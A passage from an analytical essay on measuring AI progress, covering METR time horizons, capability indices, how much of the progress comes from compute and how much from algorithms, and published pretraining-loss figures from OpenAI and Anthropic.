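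Time has a true zero and equal units, so we can compare growth in the time horizon with growth in compute. How the two compare depends on the period. The table uses the doubling times in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Training compute grew about fivefold a year, so the time horizon grew more slowly than compute over the whole period but faster after 2023.

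These rates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks for this version, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed.

### Why the models became harder to measure

In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative.

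Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom. That is 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023. The suite had too few tasks that the best models failed, and METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

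Two models that attempt the same tasks can have a clear order even when the intervals around their estimates on METR's chart overlap. Those intervals allow for the possibility that METR had picked entirely different tasks, which would often raise or lower both estimates together. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* therefore goes too far in arguing that the chart can't separate even models that obviously differ. Its example is GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals overlap substantially even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better.

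In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks restore some room at the top of the scale, but paying several experts for weeks of work on each is expensive. Open-ended tasks have no automatic pass mark. When models designed new evaluations of AI for one such task, METR's staff had to judge the results and found none of them useful.

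Kinniment and colleagues use both the time horizon and an index called the MCI, which METR obtains from a statistical model. An index can in principle rate a task by which models succeed at it, as the ECI does with benchmarks, so it doesn't have to depend on human timings that METR lacks. The drawback is that a point on an index, unlike an hour of work, means little to most people.

### How the same progress can look linear or exponential

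Lewis argues that charts of the ECI and the time horizon show the same progress with different labels on the vertical axis. The ECI has risen in a straight line since 2024, while the time horizon has risen exponentially, so people may expect steady improvement if they see only the ECI chart and explosive growth if they see only the other.

Both the formulas and the data support this. METR's curve is the ECI formula with ln h as the model's capability and ln t as the task's difficulty, so the logarithm of the time horizon is the equivalent of the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that the formula *horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)* converts their capability scores, C, into time horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and a constant gain of that size multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 each year.

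Comparing four models shows how much the choice of axis matters. Their capability scores come from Ho and colleagues, and their time horizons come from METR's January 2026 estimates.

| Model | Capability score | Gain | Time horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | | 3.5 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 0.62 | 60 minutes | 57 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 0.29 | 121 minutes | 61 minutes |
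| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.14 | 214 minutes | 93 minutes |

On the capability score, the step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the largest and the step from o3 to GPT-5 is the smallest. Measured in minutes, the order of the steps is reversed, although both scales rank the models themselves in the same order.

Lewis thinks the time horizon gives absurd answers when people read it as an amount of capability. By later estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. On that reading, the gain of 426 minutes is larger than all the field's progress up to Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 was an ordinary update released two and a half months later.

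Lewis suggests that the exponential curve comes from people rather than from AI, because the time people need for a task grows exponentially as it gets harder for them. Someone may answer a times-table question in a second but need weeks of study to answer one from a doctoral exam. If each step in difficulty multiplies the time by the same factor, a model that improves in equal steps will have an exponentially growing time horizon. On METR's suite, the horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of tasks completed.

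A task's length also depends on who does it. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors at tasks taken from METR's code, so a task that takes a contractor two hours can take an engineer 12 minutes.

The ECI avoids these exponential jumps, but its equal steps depend on assuming a logistic curve. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, the rise from 50% to 88% is two units, twice the rise from 27% to 50%. On the complementary log-log, another common S-shaped curve, the first rise is only 1.4 times the second. Lewis considers this a fairly small problem because different curves change the chart's details more than its overall shape.

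The choice of benchmarks worries Lewis more. Researchers design new tests to distinguish between current models, and the shape of the trend depends partly on those tests. If recent benchmarks contain many coding problems, a model that is good at coding will seem to have gained in general capability. The formula can adjust for harder or steeper benchmarks, but only by assuming that scores on all of them follow the same curve. Pretraining loss does not depend on a choice of benchmarks, but nobody knows how to convert it into an amount of ability.

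### The case for equal steps

Epoch AI accepts some of this. Ho and colleagues write that a single number obviously can't capture everything a model can do, and they suggest interpreting the scale by comparing familiar models. For instance, a gain of 1.05 units is one "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump". But according to Lewis, Epoch AI holds that the ECI is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is, and that a change in the trend shows a real change in the speed of progress.

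The best argument for Epoch AI's position is that the scores rise in a nearly straight line over time, even though the fitting program doesn't use release dates. It would be a strange coincidence if the units varied in size in just the way needed to hide an irregular trend. But benchmark designers do know the dates and the latest models, and they keep producing tests somewhat harder than the last ones, which could make the line straighter.

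METR defends its exponential trend by arguing that it fits the time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The fit is a good reason to expect further doublings, but it does not show that each doubling is an equal gain in capability. METR does not claim that the horizon measures capability in general, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80%-success horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own internal work.

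Someone who pays for work by the hour might still prefer METR's unit to any other. To them, a model that can do four-hour jobs is worth more than one limited to two-hour jobs, and how much the two differ in "intelligence" doesn't matter. Lewis agrees that the time horizon makes more sense as a measure of usefulness, but doubts that usefulness is proportional to it either.

Researchers outside METR have tested parts of its scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve is close to METR's assumption over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so models that can do two-minute tasks can do half-hour tasks almost as easily. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to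 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Much of the 17-fold rise between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within the easier two-to-30-minute range.

The doubling time held up better when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings. It never moved by more than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is half as long, but the horizons still double at the same rate. Only an error that grows with task length would change the rate, for example if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule that out without more data from METR.

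### What follows from the order alone

If Lewis is right, we know which models are better but not by how much. To test whether a claim depends on more than the models' order, we can stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others, keeping that order the same, and see whether the claim is still true.

"Capability grew as fast as compute" and "capability doubled" both fail this test. Claims about acceleration fail it too, such as METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own index since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026), because shrinking the upper part of the scale would turn the speed-up into steady progress. An acceleration is more believable if several measures show it, but only if they don't share kinds of tests. Lewis suspects that the ECI and the time horizon both show an acceleration in 2024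 partly because the harder tests on both scales were better at separating the new reasoning models.

Garfinkel's argument holds in part. On any scale of capability, the progress up to 2018 took more compute than people had thought. But predicting how much progress would slow down requires a scale whose steps represent equal gains in capability.

Some advances can also be compared in size. GPT-5 is a bigger advance on GPT-4 than on o3, because o3 lies between them. If one developer took six months to get from GPT-4's level to o3's and another took a year, the first progressed faster, however large the gap between those levels is.

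Even the order of models by capability is sometimes uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. When two models are close, which one is more capable depends on the task. This hardly matters for models released several years apart, because the gaps between them are large. We can tell that the models of 2026 are better than GPT-4 without a unit of capability.

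Researchers can also measure progress in compute instead of capability. If a new model matches an older one's score with a tenth of the training compute, the tenfold saving is a real ratio, because FLOP have a true zero and equal units. The comparison requires only that the two models be equally capable, and stretching the capability scale doesn't change whether they are.

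## How much of the measured progress compute accounts for

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that gives the same performance with less compute. Algorithmic progress and compute growth are both measured as ratios of FLOP, so we can compare how much each has contributed.

### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They measure how much models have improved, calculate how much of the gain the extra compute should have brought, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Economists estimate productivity growth in the same way. If a country's output grows by 3% a year, and growth in its workforce and machinery explains two of those points, they attribute the remaining point to productivity growth. Robert Solow made the method standard in 1957. A year earlier, Moses Abramovitz had called the remainder a "measure of our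 ignorance", because it includes the effects of everything economists didn't count, as well as any errors in measuring the inputs.

The part of measured AI progress that compute doesn't account for likewise includes the effects of new network designs, better training text, reinforcement learning and better-chosen settings. It also includes every error in the estimates of training compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated it from the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

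C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability and F is its training compute in FLOP. The constant k is the weight of compute, and b is the quality of the model's methods. A model with a higher b reaches the same capability with less compute.

Compute and methods improved over the same years, so a single fit to all the models could not separate their effects. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. At that rate, a developer still using GPT-4's methods would have needed about 500 times GPT-4's compute to reach GPT-5's score.

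They then subtracted the contribution of compute from each model's score to find b. They left out distilled models because their capabilities come partly from compute used to train another model. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

Growth in effective compute is the growth in compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. A year later it trains another with methods six times as efficient and five times as much compute, in line with Epoch AI's trend. The second run takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the old methods would have needed 3 × 10^26 to do as well, so effective compute has grown 30-fold. After another year at the same rates, it has grown 900-fold, but a chart of training compute would show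 only 25-fold growth.

In the formula, equal multiples of compute add equal amounts of capability, so it is fair to divide the credit between compute and algorithms by logarithms. Compute's share is ln 5/ln 30, or 47%. Compute adds 0.27 units of capability a year and algorithms add 0.30, for a total of 0.57, close to the 0.55 units a year that the best models actually gained.

On this central estimate, compute accounts for about half of the measured progress, but the share varies a lot depending on which family k comes from.

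| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) | Share of progress due to fivefold compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times (2 to 10) | 50% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1 to 10) | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7 to 50) | 35% |

Compute's share of the measured progress ranges from 100%, if there was no algorithmic progress, to 29%, if algorithmic progress was 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable ones, their estimate of algorithmic progress rose to about ninefold a year.

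All these figures assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues call this assumption the most important weakness of their approach, and they did not have enough data to test it.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to find the individual improvements that made up this total.

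One study replaced the components of a small modern Transformer with their older equivalents, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to Transformers from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, they were worth a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Published estimates for three things the study did not test (better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token) raise the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

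Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with compute. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated both trends to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical large compute budget in 2023, the ratio was 352.

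The other scale-dependent improvement was the change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 putting most of any new compute into a larger model, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing model size and training text in about equal proportion. The two recipes perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tried, but the newer one performs better at larger sizes.

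| Improvement, 2012 to 2023 | Compute saved at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers instead of LSTMs | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they could account for | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. Data selection, many small improvements, or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

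At a budget of 10^16 FLOP, the same algorithmic improvements reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 20. Chips following Moore's law would have improved 32-fold in ten years, so for someone training very small models, hardware may have improved faster than algorithms.

The share of progress we attribute to compute depends on how we assign the factor of 168 that separates 20 from 3,360, which required both new methods and larger budgets. Going from 10^16 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP multiplies compute by 1.3 million. On a logarithmic scale, the same measurements imply that algorithms account for 37% of the growth in effective compute if we credit them with the whole 3,360, but 13% if we credit them only with the 20 they would have delivered without larger budgets.

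The choice of reference model creates a similar ambiguity. Suppose a developer trains a Transformer every year with 4.1 times the compute of the year before. The design never changes, and it uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. It always needs half the compute of an ordinary Transformer, so algorithmic progress measured against that reference is zero. But its saving over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, from 1,000-fold in the first year, say, to 1,630-fold in the second, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. An analyst who used the LSTM as the reference would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress and credit it with a quarter of the growth in effective compute.

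The figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. The largest networks the researchers trained had under 30 million parameters, and they extended their trends to budgets about a million times larger than the smallest in their fits. They also found very little earlier work on scaling up LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. When they changed the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent improvements still made up most of the total. The exact multiple is therefore much less certain than the conclusion that compute and algorithms do not contribute separately.

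### Data and model design at a small scale

Patel and Han ran experiments on training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. At a fixed 10^19 FLOP, they found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes between 2019 and 2025. If these gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, and data accounts for two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

Fixing the compute budget is the cleanest way to remove the effect of growing compute, but 10^19 FLOP is about a 50-millionth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Model designs whose benefits grow with compute would look worse in such a small experiment than in a frontier run, so 3.7 is probably too low for a large developer. The figure for data could be too high or too low. A small model can train entirely on the best text available, whereas a frontier model needs so much text that its developers may have to accept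 worse text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, though the study's new dataset did about ten times better.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several other estimates. It reports that algorithmic progress has cut the training needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 since 2019. It also cites two estimates, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, for the whole of training rather than pretraining alone. The table shows what each estimate implies if compute grows fivefold a year.

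| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Share of progress due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model recipes at 10^19 FLOP (Patel and Han) | 1.9 times | 72% |
| Known improvements, 2012 to 2023 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1 times | 68% |
| Training needed to match GPT-2's loss, 2019 to 2026 | 2.5 times | 63% |
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 (the earlier study) | 2.8 times | 61% |
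| Whole of training, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 56% |
| Capability scores (Ho and colleagues) | 6 times | 47% |
| Whole of training, higher estimate | 10 times | 41% |

The estimates based on loss are all lower than those that cover all of training or use benchmarks. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning and long written reasoning raise benchmark scores, but an experiment on pretraining leaves them out. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by up to ten. But reasoning models use much more compute for each answer. A decomposition that counts only training compute attributes the effect of this extra inference compute to algorithms, so the last two rows probably understate compute's contribution.

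Estimates of compute's share of progress vary even among researchers who use the same index. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure from Epoch AI's work of 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in compute would add about 10.5 points a year, or three-quarters of the 14 points a year that the best models have gained since September 2024. Results from the Llama families imply that compute's share is about half.

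### Compute for experiments

A developer also uses compute to find better algorithms. Researchers test ideas by training many smaller models, most of which nobody outside the company sees. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models. The rest went into experiments and other training. Researchers have found similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models.

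Cunningham and colleagues separate these uses with two production functions, an economist's term for formulas that relate inputs to output:

- Capability depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the compute of the training run.
- Improvements in algorithmic efficiency depend on the work of researchers, the help they get from existing AI systems, and the compute they have for experiments and for running those systems.

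Compute appears in both functions. The decompositions described so far use only the first, so they count a discovery that took thousands of compute-intensive experiments as purely algorithmic. Suppose a company has 10^27 FLOP for research in a year and uses 10^26 of it for its final model. If the experiments lead to a method that is twice as efficient, a dataset of training runs will record 10^26 FLOP and a twofold algorithmic gain, but not the 9 × 10^26 FLOP that went into finding the method.

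Cost shares give a rough estimate of how much compute contributes to algorithmic progress. Economists often assume that an input's share of the cost equals its share of the contribution, which is true if companies spend their money where it does the most good. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which leaves about two-thirds for compute. They also assume that research staff and experimental compute have both grown about threefold a year. On those figures, compute accounts for about two-thirds of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows fivefold, compute's direct share of total progress is 59%, and adding two-thirds of the remaining 41% raises it to about 86%.

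That number depends on the assumption that more researchers can make up for fewer experiments, and vice versa. But adding experiments achieves little when good ideas are scarce, as does hiring people when experiments are scarce. Whitfill and Wu, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, tried to measure how far researchers and experiments can replace each other, but their results were inconclusive.

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), Michael Douglas and Sergiy Verstyuk found that AI patents and publications doubled about every ten years, while computing resources doubled about every two. Over a decade, compute therefore grew 32-fold while output only doubled. They argued that the number of researchers, which grew much more slowly than compute, helps explain the difference. This is good evidence that compute does not produce research on its own, but weaker evidence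 about capability, because a patent or paper may improve models a great deal or not at all.

AI systems now do part of the research, which is also changing the balance between people and compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Some spending that used to appear in the accounts as salaries will in future appear as inference compute.

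### Whether algorithms would keep improving without more compute

The split between compute and algorithmic progress matters most for forecasts of what would happen if compute stopped growing. Half or more of the current pace might continue if algorithmic progress is independent of compute growth, but much of that progress would also stop if it depends on larger training runs and more experiments.

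Some forecasters think algorithmic progress could speed up even on a fixed stock of chips, because better models would help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling research effort triples algorithmic efficiency, and that each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds 6.5 ECI points. Under these assumptions, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5 is about 0.15). Based on what AI engineers report about their own work, they put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, though they think it has been rising.

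Scale dependence makes the condition harder to meet. The measured gains in algorithmic efficiency came while training runs were growing, and the larger runs made the new methods look better than they would have on fixed hardware.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but argues that the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. Davidson's example compares models a year apart, and all its numbers are invented:

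- A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25.
- With its 2025 methods, it would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The measured gain is 10^26/(3 × 10^25), or about 3.3-fold.
- To remove the effect of growing compute, the company tests its 2026 methods at the old budget of 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, so the gain is 2.5-fold.

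The correction removes about a quarter of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. It is small because compute only tripled between the two measurements. The LSTM comparison gives a much larger correction because it tests a pre-2017 method at 2023 compute budgets.

This is a good reply to anyone who applies the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent improvements directly to current progress. But Davidson is guessing how companies measure their gains, and the figure of a quarter is also invented. A company could settle the matter by publishing the result of the 2026 test at the 2025 budget, and Davidson asks companies to release data of this kind. Fixed compute could also slow progress in a second way. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent method may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small experiment, so a developer without enough compute for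 large tests might never discover that it works.

Recent accelerations are hard to attribute for the same reason. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the ECI trend by company in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not show a similar doubling of pace until late 2025. To explain this later change, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, whereas many people credit coding agents that speed up research.

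If coding agents caused the change, the pace could keep rising as agents improve. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused it, each company got a one-time speed-up from a method that itself uses a lot of compute. Both explanations are consistent with the ECI scores alone.

Even investigators with inside access could not publicly settle such questions. Anthropic gave METR's staff confidential information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping competitors. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

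### Anthropic's disclosure and the datasets of training compute

All these decompositions require knowing how much compute each model took, and outsiders mostly guess at this for the newest models. Cunningham and colleagues describe compute estimates for models released since 2024 as uncertain. In December 2026, Anthropic showed that some of these estimates had been much too high.

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, quotes the further remark that "in many cases they used considerably less". The post notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company has not shifted compute to a later stage of training that the figure leaves out. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan concluded that training compute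 is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do.

In a reply to backslashN, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4, and the revision shows how such estimates go wrong. Anthropic publishes neither the size of its models nor the amount of text they train on. Nesov had started from the price of the service, assumed a profit margin and a level of efficiency for the chips, and worked out how large a model Anthropic could afford to run. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token then gives the training compute:

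- The earlier estimate was 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, or 78 trillion tokens. That makes 6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.
- The revised estimate is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens. That makes about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

Nesov cut the estimate by a factor of four without making any drastic changes. Nesov assumed that the chips run less efficiently, which makes the model smaller at the same price, and halved the ratio of text to parameters. The new figure is still a guess, chosen partly because it fits under Anthropic's limit.

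An error of this size can greatly change the split between compute and algorithms. Take again a developer whose effective compute grows 30-fold a year, or 900-fold in two years. Suppose a dataset shows its training compute growing 25-fold over those two years, but the last entry is four times too high. Compute really grew 6.25-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. Correcting the entry doesn't change how capable the models are, so algorithms must have improved 12-fold a year instead of sixfold. Compute's share falls from 47% to 27%.

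If the dataset had overstated every entry by the same factor, its growth rate would be correct and the split would not change. The effect of the disclosure therefore depends on whether outsiders overestimated the older Claude models by the same factor as the new ones, and Anthropic has not published the figures that would show this. Its statement also gives only an upper limit, not a value for each model, and covers only "most" of them. Nesov thinks the largest, such as Claude Fable 5, took more than 10^26 FLOP.

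The sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues dates from 2025, so errors in the compute figures for 2026 models would affect only an updated version. A researcher updating it could separate published figures from inferred ones, enter Anthropic's models as "below 10^26", and check whether the result still holds. The researcher should leave out compute estimates inferred from a model's capability, because using them to measure how capability depends on compute would be circular.

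Epoch AI's 2024 analysis defined frontier models by their training compute, so a Claude model that sets a capability record with less than 10^26 FLOP might not qualify. The fivefold annual growth in training compute for the largest runs can therefore be accurate without describing the models that people consider the best.

A model with a small final training run can still take a lot of compute to develop. If Anthropic divided its research compute as OpenAI did in 2024, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would require another 9 × 10^26 FLOP for experiments and other development work. The modest size of the training runs is therefore compatible with Kaplan's view that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly report three measurements, one of which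 is how they allocate their compute. With several years of such reports from the main developers, researchers could count experiments as an input to progress, instead of leaving their contribution in the remainder that measured inputs don't account for.

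## What the laboratories' own loss figures show

Large AI developers seldom publish the pretraining loss of their best models, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did so, twelve days apart. Scaling laws relate loss to compute, so these figures are direct evidence on whether ML capability can be inferred from compute. At OpenAI, the periods when capability rose fastest have mostly not been those when loss fell fastest. The two should coincide if more compute lowers loss and lower loss makes a model more capable.

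### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November 2026. They cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022. OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 in 2026, which means the perplexity fell from 2.7 to about 2.2. These losses aren't comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, because code is more repetitive than general text.

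OpenAI had a good reason to use private code, because public benchmarks often end up in training data and a model can then score well from memory. OpenAI had already used its internal code to assess GPT-4.5 for this reason, according to a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning developers.

Pachocki's argument that loss tracks intelligence starts from the equivalence of prediction and compression. A program can compress a text by giving short codes to tokens to which a model assigns a high probability. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. At a loss of 0.99, a million tokens of OpenAI's code would compress to about 179 kilobytes, and at a loss of 0.8, to about 144.

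To compress the code further, a model has to learn more of what determines the next token. In a file of software tests, for instance, a model that can work out what a function returns will predict the expected result better than one that has only learned what such files look like. Pachocki thinks surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through progress on compression.

Du (2024) tested language models on 12 datasets and found that pretraining loss predicted performance regardless of model size or the amount of training data. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a particular level. Researchers could identify that level only after models had passed it, so the finding gives little help in forecasting what models will be able to do as loss falls further.

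The horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart shows dates rather than compute, so outsiders can't tell whether a flat stretch means that extra compute achieved nothing or that OpenAI didn't add any. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on that axis.

### Equal losses and unequal abilities

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and a list of the drawbacks of using loss as a measure. The most important is that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's examples include several of OpenAI's models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the losses of those OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

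| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147 on its own index, so the two scales are similar in this range. If a point is about the same size on both scales, the 22-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

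The indexes may still weight skills differently. Todd could not get a clear account of how they differ for *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more tasks in which a model acts as an agent, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's.

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, but its score is 12 points lower, so Pachocki's measure would put them in the wrong order. It would correctly order GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, neither of which writes out long reasoning before answering. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is ten points higher. Loss may be a fair guide to capability among models that receive similar training after pretraining, although one pair is weak evidence.

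Anthropic's models also became more capable with little change in pretraining loss. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Anthropic released them over about eight months, so their scores rose at a rate of about 15 points a year.

### What reinforcement learning and inference compute add

Loss doesn't reflect these gains, partly because developers measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins. They also give the model the true text up to each point and have it predict only the next token, so its mistakes don't carry over into later predictions. The model can't write out intermediate reasoning before each prediction.

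Someone who uses a model to fix a program needs it to build on its own earlier output, where one uncorrected mistake can ruin everything that follows. Reinforcement learning gives the model practice at this. Suppose a base model solves 5% of a set of mathematics problems at the first attempt. Training that rewards correct attempts might raise this to 60%, with no change in pretraining loss, by teaching the model to regularly use methods it previously used only occasionally.

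Inference compute can raise the success rate without further training. If the base model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a program can check its answers, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. Long written reasoning has a similar effect when a model detects an error and tries another approach within a single answer.

Pachocki could reply that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a model already gained in pretraining. Raschka says that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. On this account, o1's gain over GPT-4o shows how much unused ability a model with GPT-4o's level of pretraining already had.

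Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its MAI-Thinking-1 model kept improving over many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, with scores on mathematics and coding tests rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. If reinforcement learning only taught a model to use what it already knows, the gains should run out once the model had learned to do that. They may still run out with more training, but the results mean that developers can convert a lot of extra compute into higher scores with the same base model.

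The pairs in Kaplan's reply are therefore compatible with a strong link between total compute and capability. Developers used compute to train o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning, and the models use more each time they answer a user. The pairs do contradict the narrower idea that pretraining compute determines a model's capability through its effect on pretraining loss.

### Comparing companies and setting limits

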